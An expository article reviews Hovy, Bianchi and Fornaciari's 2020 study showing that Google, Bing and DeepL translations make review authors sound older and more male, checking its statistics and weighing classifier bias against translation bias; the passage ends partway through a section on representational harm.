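# "You Sound Just Like Your Father": Hovy, Bianchi and Fornaciari's study of how machine translation changes an author's apparent age and gender

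## What the study asked and how it measured the answer

Developers of machine translation have mostly worked on getting the content across, but a system can do that and still change who seems to be speaking. In *You Sound Just Like Your Father*, Hovy, Bianchi and Fornaciari (2020) give the example of a lover's greeting translated as "I am entirely pleased to see you", which keeps the message but sounds like someone else. They asked whether commercial systems alter the apparent age and gender of the people whose texts they translate. They tested Google Translate, Bing and DeepL on customer reviews and concluded that translation made the reviewers sound, on average, older and more male than they were.

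All three authors worked at Bocconi University in Milan. They presented the study as a short paper in July 2020 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), one of the main conferences on language technology. They also released their data. In 2017, Rabinovich and colleagues had shown that translation weakens the signal of an author's gender, but not whether the resulting errors more often make authors seem male or female.

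Grammar can cause part of the change. Someone who writes "I am tired" in English doesn't reveal their gender, but in Italian a man would write *stanco* and a woman *stanca*, so the translation system has to choose one. The study covers such cases along with all other features of a text's style, from word choice to punctuation.

The question only makes sense if writing carries traces of its author's age and gender, and at the level of groups it does. *Cross-lingual syntactic variation over age and gender* (Johannsen, Hovy and Søgaard, 2015) analysed the grammar of online reviews from eleven countries. In all eleven, men used numerals more often (by 32%) and women used pronouns more often (by 11%). In eight, reviewers over 45 used more nouns than reviewers under 35. Some of this comes from what people review, because men wrote most of the reviews of computers and car lights, which tend to include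 model numbers and prices. A single review is weak evidence of its author's age or gender, but the patterns become clearer over a few hundred reviews.

To explain their result, Hovy and colleagues propose that translation systems have learned from too much text by older men. They call this "overexposure" and say it creates a self-reinforcing loop, presumably because translated text ends up on the web, where developers collect training data for the next system. The term comes from Hovy and Spruit's *The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing* (2016), which uses it slightly differently, for research topics that get so much attention that people overrate their importance. Hovy and Spruit discussed lopsided training data under the term "exclusion."

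Hovy and Prabhumoye's *Five sources of bias in natural language processing* (2021) gives the idea some historical support. They point out that many data sets consist of newspaper text from the 1980s and 1990s, mostly by white, middle-aged, educated men. But they are discussing programs for grammatical analysis there, and they class the translation result as bias that models amplify, not bias in the data. Hovy, Bianchi and Fornaciari examined only the three systems' output, not their training data. They inferred overexposure because the systems drift in similar ways and translations into English drift more than translations out of it.

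### The reviews and their labels

The study needed texts of the same kind in several languages, by authors of known age and gender. They came from Trustpilot, a website where customers rate companies with one to five stars and a written comment. Hovy, Johannsen and Søgaard had introduced these reviews as a research corpus in *User review sites as a resource for large-scale sociolinguistic studies* (2015), arguing that they offer more text than hand-collected studies and more information about authors than most social media. The 2020 study uses the Dutch, English, French, German and Italian reviews, since both the corpus and the translation systems covered these languages well enough. For English, Hovy, Bianchi and Fornaciari chose American reviews because they took American English to be the variety that translation engines mostly handle.

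For each language, Hovy and colleagues drew a test set of about 400 reviews, half by women and half by men. They matched the age groups (15–24, 25–54, 55–64, and 65 or over) to the national age pyramids in the CIA World Factbook, leaving out under-15s because Trustpilot had too few of them. Men wrote far more of the reviews in the full corpus, so without the gender balancing a reader could not easily tell a male-sounding translation from a mostly male sample. In Italian the imbalance was so strong that the test set only reached 48% women and 52% men. These actual shares are the true split ("gold" in the paper's tables), and every later comparison is made against them.

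The study used the remaining reviews for training, about 5,000 per language, again balanced by gender and matched by age. The amount of Italian data limited the size of these sets. When Johannsen and colleagues counted, Trustpilot had about 132,000 Italian users and 648,000 American ones, and no more than a tenth of either group had a known age. The other languages could have had larger training sets, but then a difference between languages could have come from better training alone.

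A Trustpilot profile required only a name. Gender, birth year and location were optional, and the site offered two genders. Hovy (2015), in *Demographic Factors Improve Classification Performance*, filled in missing genders from first names. If at least three users with a given name had stated a gender, and at least 95% of them had stated the same one, Hovy assigned it to the users with that name who hadn't stated one. Johannsen and colleagues did the same separately for each language (Angel is a man's name in Spanish), which on average doubled the amount of gender information.

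Hovy, Bianchi and Fornaciari do not say whether the 2020 sample contains such guessed labels. They write only that they kept reviews with both age and gender information, and do not mention first names. *Wisdom of Instruction-Tuned Language Model Crowds* (Plaza-del-Arco, Nozza and Hovy, 2023) calls the Trustpilot labels self-declared, and *SocioProbe* (2022) calls them self-identified, but neither description settles the question, because both papers use the 2015 data, for which Hovy describes the first-name rule.

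Requiring a known age probably reduces the number of guessed gender labels, since reviewers who entered a birth year are more likely to have entered a gender too. Any wrong labels would make the classifiers somewhat worse, but would not by themselves produce a shift between an original review and its translation, because both have the same author label.

### The classifiers

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled texts to guess a property of a new text. Hovy and colleagues trained ten of them on original reviews, not translations, with one for gender and one for age group in each language.

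The input is every sequence of two to six characters in a review. The words "so happy", with an underscore for the space, contain 25 such sequences, among them *so*, *o_*, *hap*, *_happ* and *_happy*. These sequences capture words, word endings, spelling habits and punctuation, and the method needs no dictionary or grammar for any of the five languages. In Italian, the *nca* of *stanca* could count as evidence of a female author. The sequences also capture topics, so a classifier can use *laptop* as easily as *so happy*.

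The method is logistic regression, which gives each sequence a weight, adds up the weighted sequences in a review and turns the sum into a probability:

P(female) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Each x measures the presence of one sequence in the review, each w is that sequence's weight, and b is a constant. If the probability is above one half, the classifier predicts "female". For age, it calculates four probabilities and picks the highest. There are far more possible sequences than reviews, so the weights could easily fit chance patterns in the training set. A penalty on large weights (L2 regularization) limits this. Hovy and colleagues set the penalty's strength by three-fold cross-validation, training on two thirds of the data and testing on the remaining third, in rotation.

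They report the classifiers' performance as macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For a single group, precision is the share of texts assigned to the group that belong to it, and recall is the share of the group's texts that the classifier assigns to it. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the groups' F1 scores, so the few reviewers over 65 count as much as the many between 25 and 54.

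| Macro-F1 | German | English | French | Italian | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (two groups) | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Age (four groups) | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.49 |

Tossing a coin would score about 0.5 on gender. The gender classifiers beat that, but not by much, and more than one in three of their guesses is wrong. The age scores are better than they look, because a classifier that always answered "25–54" could not score above 0.25. Hovy and colleagues do not say whether the scores come from the test sets or from cross-validation.

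Hovy and colleagues also tried a convolutional neural network, which learns to detect short patterns anywhere in a text, and input representations from the language model BERT. Neither did significantly better than their simpler method, and they suspect that both had too many parameters for the amount of data.

Other studies of the same corpus report similar scores. For English, German and French, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues list gender scores of 0.54 to 0.60 for logistic regression and 0.63 to 0.65 for transformers, the type of neural network that includes BERT. They also prompted four open language models, much weaker than today's, and the best result was 0.62 in English and no better than chance in German. *You Are What You Write* (Plant, Giuffrida and Gkatzia, 2022) reports F1 scores for gender between 0.59 and 0.64 from three multilingual models.

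A classifier that is only moderately accurate about individuals can still give a good estimate of a group's makeup. If it classifies 200 women and 200 men and gets 130 of each right, it labels 130 women and 70 men as female. That makes 200 of the 400, so the predicted split is 50:50, the same as the real one. The estimate is wrong only when the classifier mislabels more people of one gender than the other.

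### Classifier bias and translation bias

Hovy and colleagues used all three systems to translate each non-English test set into English, and the English test set into the other four languages. This produced 24 translated sets, or about 9,600 reviews. They ran each text through the classifier trained on that text's current language. For a German review, the German classifier therefore makes one prediction from the original, and the English classifier makes three, from the Google, Bing and DeepL translations. They translated in both directions to see whether the effect depends on the target language.

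The prediction on the untranslated text, or own-language prediction, is the control. Suppose the German classifier labels 55% of a gender-balanced set of reviews as male. The extra five points are classifier bias, because nothing has been translated yet. If the English classifier then labels 56% of the translated reviews as male, translation has added almost no skew. If it labels 65% as male, Hovy and colleagues attribute the additional skew to translation bias. This assumes that the English classifier is itself no more skewed on translated German than the German classifier is on the original, which is open to doubt.

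To put a number on the distance between a predicted split and the true one, they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they differ:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) × ln(P(i) / Q(i))

P(i) is the predicted share of group i, Q(i) is its true share, and the sum runs over all groups. For a predicted split of 40% women and 60% men against a true 50:50, this gives 0.4 × ln 0.8 + 0.6 × ln 1.2, or 0.020. Hovy and colleagues do not print the formula, but their gender figures fit this version, with natural logarithms. A prediction of 60% women also gives 0.020, so the percentages are needed to tell which way the prediction is skewed.

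Nor does KL divergence show whether a gap of that size could be chance. For this they use a chi-squared test on a table with the true counts in one row, the predicted counts in the other and a column for each group:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

O is the count in a cell, and E is the count expected there if both rows came from the same underlying split. If the top row has 200 women and 200 men and the bottom row has 160 women and 240 men, E is 180 women and 220 men in each row, and χ² is 8.1. With two rows and two columns, a value above 3.84 corresponds to p < 0.05, which the paper marks with one star, and a value above 6.63 corresponds to p < 0.01, which it marks with two. In a balanced set of 400 reviews, the predicted split therefore has to move to about 43:57 for the paper to mark it with a star.

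The stars refer to tests of each prediction against the true split. No test compares a translation with the own-language prediction, although the argument for translation bias depends on that comparison. The paper gives only the percentages and KL values for it, side by side. The test also treats the two rows as separate samples, although they describe the same 400 people. Anyone repeating the study could use McNemar's test, which compares the number of reviews whose predicted gender changes from "female" to "male" after translation with the number that change the other way.

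## What it found for gender and age

In 12 of the 24 translated sets, the predicted gender split differed significantly from the true one. Nine of the 12 sounded too male, and the other three, all translated from English into German, sounded too female. The gender result therefore depends heavily on the language and the direction of translation, and Hovy and colleagues report the two directions separately.

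### Gender: translations into English

Each cell below gives the percentages of women and men (women:men), followed by the KL divergence from the true split. Two stars mark p ≤ 0.01.

| Translated from | German | French | Italian | Dutch | Average KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True split | 50:50 | 50:50 | 48:52 | 50:50 | |
| Original text | 48:52 (0.001) | 47:53 (0.002) | 47:53 (0.000) | 49:51 (0.000) | 0.000 |
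| Google | 37:63∗∗ (0.034) | 49:51 (0.000) | 37:63∗∗ (0.026) | 47:53 (0.001) | 0.015 |
| Bing | 35:65∗∗ (0.045) | 48:52 (0.001) | 43:57 (0.006) | 47:53 (0.002) | 0.013 |
| DeepL | 35:65∗∗ (0.045) | 49:51 (0.000) | 36:64∗∗ (0.033) | 44:56 (0.007) | 0.021 |

The own-language predictions all skew slightly male, by at most three percentage points. Translation changes the predicted split most for German. The German classifier attributed 48% of the original reviews to women, while the English classifier attributed only 35–37% of the translations to women. Hovy and colleagues report this as a swing of up to 15 points, measured from the true split. Measured from the own-language prediction, the swing is up to 13 points, or about 52 of the 400 reviews.

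Italian falls from 47% to 36% with DeepL and 37% with Google. With Bing it falls only to 43%, which is not significantly different from the true split. Dutch falls from 49% to between 44% and 47%, and these differences are not significant either.

For French, the predicted gender split hardly changes after translation, and it ends up slightly closer to the true split. Hovy and colleagues call most of the French translations demographically faithful, but this can only refer to the totals. Many French reviewers could have changed apparent gender without affecting the split if the changes in each direction roughly cancelled out.

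The German reviews translated by DeepL can serve to check the arithmetic. The predicted split is 35:65 and the true one is 50:50, so:

KL = 0.35 × ln(0.35/0.50) + 0.65 × ln(0.65/0.50) = −0.125 + 0.171 = 0.046

The paper reports 0.045, probably because Hovy and his colleagues used exact counts rather than rounded percentages. *Gender and Age Bias in Commercial Machine Translation* (Bianchi, Fornaciari, Hovy and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up chapter, notes that KL divergence has no upper limit and that its value depends on which distribution comes first. Neither point matters much here, because swapping the two distributions gives 0.047, and when the true split is 50:50, KL cannot exceed ln 2 (about 0.69), the score if a classifier labelled every author a man.

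For the chi-squared test, assume exactly 400 reviews. The true row then has 200 women and 200 men, the predicted row has 140 and 260, and the expected counts are 170 and 230 in each row. Every count is off by 30:

χ² = 2 × 30²/170 + 2 × 30²/230 = 10.6 + 7.8 = 18.4

That is far above the 6.63 needed for p = 0.01. The Dutch reviews translated by DeepL, at 44:56, reach only 2.9, below the 3.84 needed for p = 0.05.

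Five of the 12 cells are significant, all leaning male and all from German or Italian. They are also significant when compared with the own-language predictions. With 400 reviews and the rounded percentages, the same formula gives 13.9 for German through DeepL or Bing, 9.9 for German through Google, 10.0 for Italian through DeepL and 8.2 for Italian through Google. These values are only a rough guide, since both predictions concern the same people.

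### Gender: translations out of English

For translation from English, there is only one set of originals, the American reviews. Their true split was 50:50, and the English classifier predicted 49:51. One star means p ≤ 0.05.

| Translated into | German | French | Italian | Dutch | Average KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 59:41∗ (0.015) | 49:51 (0.000) | 45:55 (0.004) | 40:60∗∗ (0.020) | 0.010 |
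| Bing | 58:42∗ (0.013) | 52:48 (0.001) | 44:56 (0.007) | 43:57∗ (0.010) | 0.008 |
| DeepL | 58:42∗ (0.011) | 54:46 (0.003) | 41:59∗ (0.016) | 40:60∗∗ (0.019) | 0.012 |

Seven of these 12 cells are significant, four of them male and three female. If they are compared with the English classifier's 49:51 split instead of the true split, Dutch through Bing is no longer significant (χ² is about 2.9), but the other six still are at the 5% level.

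Reviews translated from English into German sound more female, whichever system translated them, while reviews translated from German into English sound more male. Hovy and colleagues suggest that one effect could be the inverse of the other, but they don't pursue the idea. The reversal is important for judging whether the classifiers are responsible for the shift.

Translating from Dutch into English lowered the predicted share of women by two to five percentage points, while translating from English into Dutch lowered it by six to nine. French stayed close to an even gender split in this direction too, leaning slightly towards women in the Bing and DeepL versions.

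### How general the male shift is

On a simple average across the 12 sets translated into English, the classifier attributed about 42% of reviews to women, compared with 48% for the originals. But across the 12 sets translated out of English, the average was about 49%, the same as for the English originals.

The average KL values are about 0.016 for translation into English and 0.010 for translation out of it. KL measures the size of a shift but not its direction, so these averages can't show whether the problem out of English is a milder form of the one into English. German's shift towards women and Dutch's shift towards men both raise the average KL, but they largely cancel in the percentages.

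German also accounts for nearly all the gap between the two directions. Without it, the average share of women is 44% into English and 45% out of English.

The abstract goes further than these numbers, stating that the three systems make samples "from five languages" sound older and more male than the originals. For gender, the tables support this strongly for German and Italian into English and for English into Dutch, but weakly for English into Italian, where only DeepL's result is significant. Translation between French and English in either direction shows no significant shift, nor does Dutch into English, and English into German shifts toward female. Hovy and colleagues are more careful in their conclusion, where they describe the results out of English as "more mixed", though with "similar tendencies".

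Of the three systems, Bing has the lowest average KL in both directions and DeepL the highest. Most of Bing's advantage when translating into English comes from Italian, where its 43% is well above the other two systems' figures. With only four languages in each direction, this is weak evidence for ranking the systems.

Bianchi, Nozza and Hovy (2021), in *Language Invariant Properties in Natural Language Processing*, reclassified the German and Italian Google translations from the 2020 study. This partial recalculation gives some idea of how stable the numbers are. They used the same kind of classifier as the 2020 study, and then a second kind that represents each review by a numerical summary from a multilingual language model.

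| KL from the true split, Google into English | 2020 study | 2021, character sequences | 2021, language-model summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.034 | 0.022 | 0.030 |
| Italian | 0.026 | 0.034 | 0.034 |

Texts from both languages again sounded more male in English, but the size of the shift varied even with the same translations and the same type of classifier. For German, a KL of 0.022 corresponds to about 40% women, compared with 37% in the 2020 study. A difference of two or three points between systems or languages is too small to support strong conclusions. Bianchi and colleagues reused the translations, so their recalculation tests the classification step but doesn't show how translation would affect other texts.

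### Age

The paper gives less evidence for age than for gender. Hovy and colleagues present the age results as smoothed curves rather than a table of percentages, and only for the originals and their translations into English. In their discussion, they describe translations into English as sounding older than translations into other languages, but they report no age results for those other translations.

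They first used the four age groups from the sampling. The predictions came reasonably close to the true age distribution in every language, but the classifiers always put too many authors in the largest group, 25–54. This happened with both the originals and the translations, which suggests classifier bias.

Hovy and colleagues do not explain this skew, but the training data is a likely cause. It contained equal numbers of women and men, but far more 25-to-54-year-olds than people in any other age group. The largest age group is the safest guess when a short review contains few clues to its author's age.

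Hovy and colleagues then split the authors by decade into seven groups, from the teens to the 70s and over. This showed a clearer pattern, in which the mismatch came mostly from placing too many authors in their 50s. They conclude that English translations from all the languages, by all three systems, "sound much older than they are".

The four-group test could easily miss such a shift, because the 25–54 band covers thirty years. If translation makes a 30-year-old sound 52, the author stays in that band and the distribution does not change. Only a shift past 54 would show up. Ages 50 to 54 fall below that cutoff, so part of the excess of authors who sound in their 50s is counted in the band that was already the largest.

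Hovy and colleagues attach two caveats to the decade results. The classifiers performed worse with seven age groups than with four, as expected when about 5,000 training reviews are split among more groups. The proportions in each decade may also not match the real population, because the sampling fixed only the sizes of the four broad groups. The 25–54 group, for instance, may not have the right balance of people in their 30s and 40s.

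Predicting that too many authors are in their 50s does not necessarily make authors older on average, because it raises the apparent age of a 25-year-old but lowers that of a 75-year-old. The average rises only if the misplaced authors gain more years in total than they lose. Hovy and colleagues do not report an average predicted age, and their discussion does not separate the excess of 50-somethings in the translations from any excess in the own-language predictions. The claim that translation makes authors sound older is therefore less secure than the claim about gender, at least for German and Italian.

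### The explanation from training data

Hovy and colleagues attribute the shift to biased training data, partly because all three systems change the author's apparent age and gender in similar ways. Google, Microsoft and DeepL built their systems separately, but training on similar collections of text could explain the similarity. The shift is stronger in translations into English, and Hovy and colleagues suggest this is because there may be more unevenly selected text in English.

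A surplus of male-authored English text could explain why German and Italian reviews sound more male in English. It does not explain why Dutch and French reviews barely change when the same systems translate them into English, or why reviews shift further toward male when translated into Dutch than out of it. The shift toward female in translations into German would need a separate explanation, since nobody has proposed that German training data comes mostly from women. The argument about English also depends on the gap between translating into and out of English, which nearly disappears when German is excluded.

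The explanation remains a hypothesis because the study did not examine the systems' training data. A direct test would train two translation systems on texts by writers whose gender is known, one mostly on texts by men and the other on a balanced mix. If the first system's translations of the same reviews sounded more male, training data would be a cause.

Hovy, Bianchi and Fornaciari showed a shift in authors' apparent age and gender after translation and inferred its cause, but later accounts sometimes present the cause as something they showed. Bocconi University's 2022 news item *How to Make Language Technologies More Inclusive* says that a system trained mostly on documents by middle-aged men will produce translations that sound like such men, "as Hovy and co-authors showed in a paper".

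The findings describe Google Translate, Bing and DeepL as they were in 2020 or earlier. The paper doesn't give version numbers or dates for the translations.

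## Whether the translation or the classifier causes the shift

To judge gender in all the English translations, Hovy and colleagues used a classifier trained on original American reviews. The translated reviews differ from that training data because they are translations and because their writers live in European countries, where people may review other products and write about them differently. Either difference could make the classifier misclassify more women as men, even if a human reader noticed no change in the author's voice.

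The own-language prediction cannot rule this out, because it comes from a different classifier reading the original text.

### How small an error is enough

Suppose, to take an invented example, that the English classifier correctly labels 62% of the women and 66% of the men in American reviews. If the sample is half women and half men, the share it labels as female is:

0.5 × 0.62 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.66) = 0.48

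Now suppose that on translated German reviews its recall is 0.45 for women and 0.75 for men:

0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.35

The study found the same share for German reviews translated by Bing and DeepL. Yet the classifier's accuracy has fallen only from 0.64 to 0.60, a drop that would be easy to overlook.

If a classifier labels 35% of a balanced sample as women, its recall is 0.30 higher for men than for women, but its accuracy can vary. With recalls of 0.49 for women and 0.79 for men, accuracy is 0.64, as good as on the originals. With recalls of 0.35 and 0.65, accuracy is 0.50, and the predicted labels are unrelated to the authors' gender. Hovy and colleagues report the predicted shares for the translations but not the recalls, so a reader can't tell which case applies.

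Researchers call this way of estimating a group's makeup "classify and count". According to *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023), a classifier with fixed recalls gives an unbiased estimate only when the group has one particular true share. With the first pair of recalls above, that share is 47% women, close to the balance of the test sets, and with the second pair it is 31%. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) adds that the method can give biased estimates when new data differ from the training data, as translated reviews do here.

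An earlier experiment suggests that the loss of accuracy can be much larger than in the example. In *Motivating Personality-aware Machine Translation*, Mirkin, Nowson and colleagues (2015) trained a gender classifier on English tweets that was right about 80.5% of English-language authors. On tweets machine-translated into English, it was right about 62.6% of Spanish authors, 61.7% of Italian and 53.2% of Dutch, where guessing would give 50%. Classifiers trained on the original Spanish, Italian and Dutch tweets reached 82.8%, 80.0% and 67.6%. The samples were small, with only 34 Dutch and 38 Italian authors, and the results don't show which gender the errors favoured.

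### What translation does to the signal of gender

In *Personalized Machine Translation* (2016, final version 2017), Rabinovich, Mirkin and colleagues instead trained and tested a separate classifier on each kind of text: originals, human translations and machine translations. They did this because original and translated English differed more clearly in their data than men's and women's English did. Linguists call the features that distinguish translated text "translationese".

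They used speeches from the European Parliament (the Europarl corpus), translated between English and French and between English and German, and TED talks translated from English into French. They took the politicians' gender mainly from Wikidata and filled the gaps with first names, photographs and manual checks. To keep topics from influencing the classifiers, they gave them only function words, such as *the* and *must*, and sequences of three parts of speech.

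Each classifier judged passages of about 1,000 words, far longer than a typical customer review. The slides for the conference talk on *Personalized Machine Translation* (2017) call it "practically impossible" to classify gender from units as small as a sentence.

| Accuracy (%) | Original | Human translation | Ordinary machine translation | Gender-aware machine translation (better of two versions) |
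|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europarl, French to English | 81.4 | 75.0 | 77.6 | 81.4 |
| Europarl, German to English | 76.1 | 68.2 | 69.6 | 76.6 |
| Europarl, English to French | 77.3 | 56.5 | 60.1 | 65.3 |
| Europarl, English to German | 77.1 | 59.7 | 63.9 | 69.5 |
| TED, English to French | 80.4 | 73.8 | 70.7 | 77.7 |

Human translation also weakened the signal of the author's gender, and in the parliamentary speeches it did so more than machine translation. Rabinovich and colleagues suggest that this may be partly due to heavy editing of the proceedings and traces of the translators' own gender.

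The classifier misclassified women and men at almost equal rates. For German speeches in ordinary machine translation, recall was 0.69 for women and 0.70 for men. This does not contradict the male shift in the 2020 study, because a classifier trained on a balanced set of translations learns to separate women's translations from men's, and would predict a roughly even split even if translation had made everyone sound more male. The method can measure how much of the gender signal survives translation, but not whether the whole sample has shifted in one direction.

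Rabinovich and colleagues also looked at which words indicated a speaker's gender, and found that markers from the source language survive translation. In original English speeches, *must* was a sign of a male speaker. In English translated from French, it was a sign of a female speaker, because it stood for *doit* and *doivent*, which women used more in French. A classifier trained on original English speeches would therefore count a Frenchwoman's *must* as evidence that the speaker was male. *Also* and *very*, two of the strongest markers in original English, lost almost all their predictive value in translation.

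This kind of misreading could have affected the 2020 study, although nobody has shown that it did. Reviews and parliamentary speeches contain different markers, and the reviews translated from French showed no overall shift.

The gender-aware systems in the last column of the table used separate translation components for men's and women's texts. For German to English, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 76.6%, about the same as for the German originals, and a standard measure of translation quality hardly changed. But these systems need the author's gender as input, and part of the gain may come from adding typical male or female words. For example, the gender-aware system translated a Frenchman's *vraiment* as "exactly", a male marker in English, where the ordinary system and the human translator had both written "really".

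### The reversal in German

Comparing the two directions of translation can help test the rival explanations. If German reviews have a style that sounds male next to American reviews, the shift should reverse with the direction of translation, because American reviews would sound female next to German ones. If translation systems push every author towards a male style, the shift should be towards male in both directions.

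A rough calculation can separate the two patterns. The first two columns below show how the predicted share of women changes from the own-language prediction when text is translated into and out of English, averaged over Google, Bing and DeepL. The common part is the average of the two changes, and the reversing part is half their difference (into English minus out of English).

| Percentage points | Into English | Out of English | Common part | Reversing part |
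|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | −12.3 | +9.3 | −1.5 | −10.8 |
| French | +1.7 | +2.7 | +2.2 | −0.5 |
| Italian | −8.3 | −5.7 | −7.0 | −1.3 |
| Dutch | −3.0 | −8.0 | −5.5 | +2.5 |

For German, nearly all of the shift reverses, as we would expect if national styles differ. This is a problem for the training-data explanation, because German into English is the study's most striking result and the one that a mismatch between German and American reviews explains best.

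A difference in national style cannot explain the results for Italian and Dutch. Reviews in both languages sound more male after translation into English, and American reviews sound more male after translation into Italian or Dutch. Translation bias can explain this pattern, but so can a tendency of these classifiers to label translated text as male, whatever its original language.

Grammar might explain part of the Italian result, since a translation system may default to masculine forms such as *stanco* ("tired"). But French also marks gender this way, and American reviews did not sound more male when translated into French.

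The calculation assumes that the two effects can be added together. The smaller numbers in the table may be due to chance, because a share predicted from 400 reviews has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and averaging three translations of the same reviews does little to reduce it. All the results for translation out of English come from the same 400 American reviews.

### The test with English paraphrases

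The strongest further evidence from the group behind the 2020 study comes from their 2021 work on language invariant properties, properties that should stay the same when a text changes its wording. Bianchi and colleagues define them formally. Let t be a transformation, such as translation, that turns each text a in a set A into another text t(a), and let p be a function that gives a property of a text. The property is invariant if:

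p(a) = p(t(a)) for every a in A

In Bianchi and colleagues' benchmark, a classifier takes the place of p. The benchmark compares only totals, although the definition applies to each text. It also requires either one classifier that works across languages or a separate classifier for each of the two languages. When they use two classifiers, Bianchi and colleagues assume that both have similar biases. They acknowledge that otherwise a skew could come from the translation or from the classifiers.

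Bianchi and colleagues' rerun of the German and Italian translations doesn't solve this problem. It showed that the male shift doesn't depend on character sequences, but they still trained a separate classifier for each language, so the English one was again trained on American originals.

Hovy, Bianchi and Fornaciari also paraphrased English reviews with Pegasus, a language model adapted to rewording sentences, and used the same classifier on the originals and the paraphrases. It labelled more of the paraphrases as male. The KL divergence from the true split was 0.018 (p < 0.01), which corresponds to labelling about 40% of a balanced sample as women. Because the writers, the language and the classifier stayed the same, differences between countries or classifiers can't explain the result.

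The test doesn't show that the paraphrases would sound male to a person. The classifier was trained on text that people wrote themselves, and it may mislabel any text that a machine has reworded. It also has only two labels, so if rewording removes cues to a woman's gender without adding male ones, the classifier may label the text "male" even though a reader would find it neutral.

Bianchi and colleagues saw this kind of flattening in another test, where paraphrasing made hateful tweets look less hateful, in one case by dropping the word "Savage". But translating Spanish tweets into English with DeepL hardly changed the predicted balance of positive and negative tweets, so their method does not always find a shift.

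Later work on language models shows that rewording can affect some of a classifier's labels more than others. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), classifiers guessed writers' native languages from their academic abstracts. After language models rewrote the abstracts, one classifier rarely chose the British English label. In *The Assistant Erased You* (2026), rewriting by an AI assistant removed more than three quarters of the signal that identifies individual authors but kept the meaning close to the original. Neither result concerns gender, but both make it risky to assume that a classifier trained on original text works equally well on rewritten text.

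### How people and language models guess

No human reader judged the translations in the 2020 study. This matters because the study's title and conclusions are about how authors *sound*, and people and classifiers make different mistakes.

Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues (2014), in *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard*, collected about 42,000 guesses through an online game. Players saw 20 to 40 tweets by one of 200 Dutch Twitter users and guessed the author's gender and age. The majority guessed gender correctly for 84% of the users, and mistook 16 men for women and 16 women for men. An automatic classifier disagreed with the majority on 52 of the 200 users.

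In *Analyzing Biases in Human Perception of User Age and Gender from Text*, Flekova, Carpenter and colleagues (2016) had nine American raters judge the gender of each of 2,607 Twitter users. The majority judgment mistook men for women more often than the reverse, whereas a classifier given the same users' tweets more often mistook women for men. A classifier's male skew therefore doesn't guarantee that people would also perceive the writing as more male.

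Both studies found that people underestimate the age of older authors, and Nguyen's players also overestimated the age of young ones. Some of the cues that Flekova and colleagues identified indirectly support the claim that translation makes authors sound older. Raters took longer words as a sign of age and short colloquial words as a sign of youth, so if a translation system replaces slang with standard vocabulary, readers may well think the author is a few years older.

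Some language models make a similar mistake with formal writing. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three short exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each answer to its author: a 17-year-old man, a 28-year-old woman or a 45-year-old man. The teenager's answer was the most formal. In a second test, the models estimated the teenager's age without a list of options, and Lee counted an estimate as correct if it was within three years of 17 or gave a range that included 17.

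| Model | Gave the teenager's answer to an adult | Estimated the teenager's age correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 8% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 81% | 0% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 81% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 90% | 0% |

Random matching would be wrong 67% of the time. Lee chose the texts because they go against the stereotype, and there are only three of them, so the percentages don't measure how often models misjudge age in general. Lee also had no human raters for comparison. Still, the results are a reason not to replace human readers with language models in a study of translation.

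### The missing controls

The easiest check requires no new translations. Hovy and colleagues released their data, so anyone could retrain the English classifier and calculate its recall for women and men on each translated set. If its accuracy were close to 50%, the predicted split between women and men would be weak evidence of how the authors sound.

Running the English classifier on human translations of the same reviews would show whether the machine is responsible. If it also labelled too many of these as male, the cause would have to be something that human and machine translations share, such as German subject matter or translationese. Mirkin and colleagues made a similar comparison using French TEDx talks. A classifier trained on English talks correctly identified the gender of 60.0% of speakers from human translations and 52.1% from machine translations. With 61 talks, the difference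 is about five speakers, and they did not report whether the additional errors leaned male or female.

Training the classifier on translated text would remove the mismatch between originals and translations, but that text should not come from the translation system being tested, for the same reason that applies to Rabinovich's classifiers. Researchers could instead train it on human translations and then test it on machine translations of other reviews from the same country. Any remaining shift toward male predictions would be harder to attribute to translationese in general.

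Another option is to use features that mean much the same in every language. *Bleaching Text* (van der Goot, Ljubešić and colleagues, 2018) replaced words with abstract patterns such as their length, punctuation and emoji. A classifier trained on these patterns in four languages predicted gender in a fifth language with an average accuracy of 63.9%, compared with 56.3% for one trained on words. Such a classifier could assess both an original and its translation, though it would miss any shift in word choice.

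Round-trip translation would control for national differences. Researchers could translate American reviews into German and back, then run the same classifier on the originals and the round-trip versions. This resembles the paraphrase test but uses the translation systems themselves. It would not show which of the two translations caused a shift, and the classifier might still mislabel the translated text.

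Human raters could settle that last point by judging the same two English versions without knowing which had been translated. Each rater should see only one version of a review, so that nobody recognises it. Flekova and colleagues found that accuracy on gender hardly improved beyond five raters per author, so 400 reviews in two versions would take about 4,000 judgments.

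## What harm the shift may do, and what later work found

Hovy and colleagues say very little about harm. They assume that a translation should not change a person's apparent gender, and they warn of a self-reinforcing loop, but they don't discuss how the change affects the reviewers or their readers. Later authors called the result a "representational harm", a term that does not appear in the paper.

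### How others have classified the harm

In their survey *Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues (2021) sorted earlier studies by the harm each one addressed. They started from the researcher Kate Crawford's distinction between representational harm, which affects how a social group is portrayed or made visible, and allocational harm, which deprives people of an opportunity or a resource.

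Savoldi and colleagues' survey then divided representational harm into stereotyping and under-representation. A system stereotypes if, for instance, it uses feminine forms for teachers and masculine forms for lecturers. Under-representation can affect the language used *about* a group, as when a system translates women mentioned in a text as men. It can also affect the language used *by* a group, when a system doesn't preserve how the group's members express themselves. The researchers put the 2020 study in this last category.

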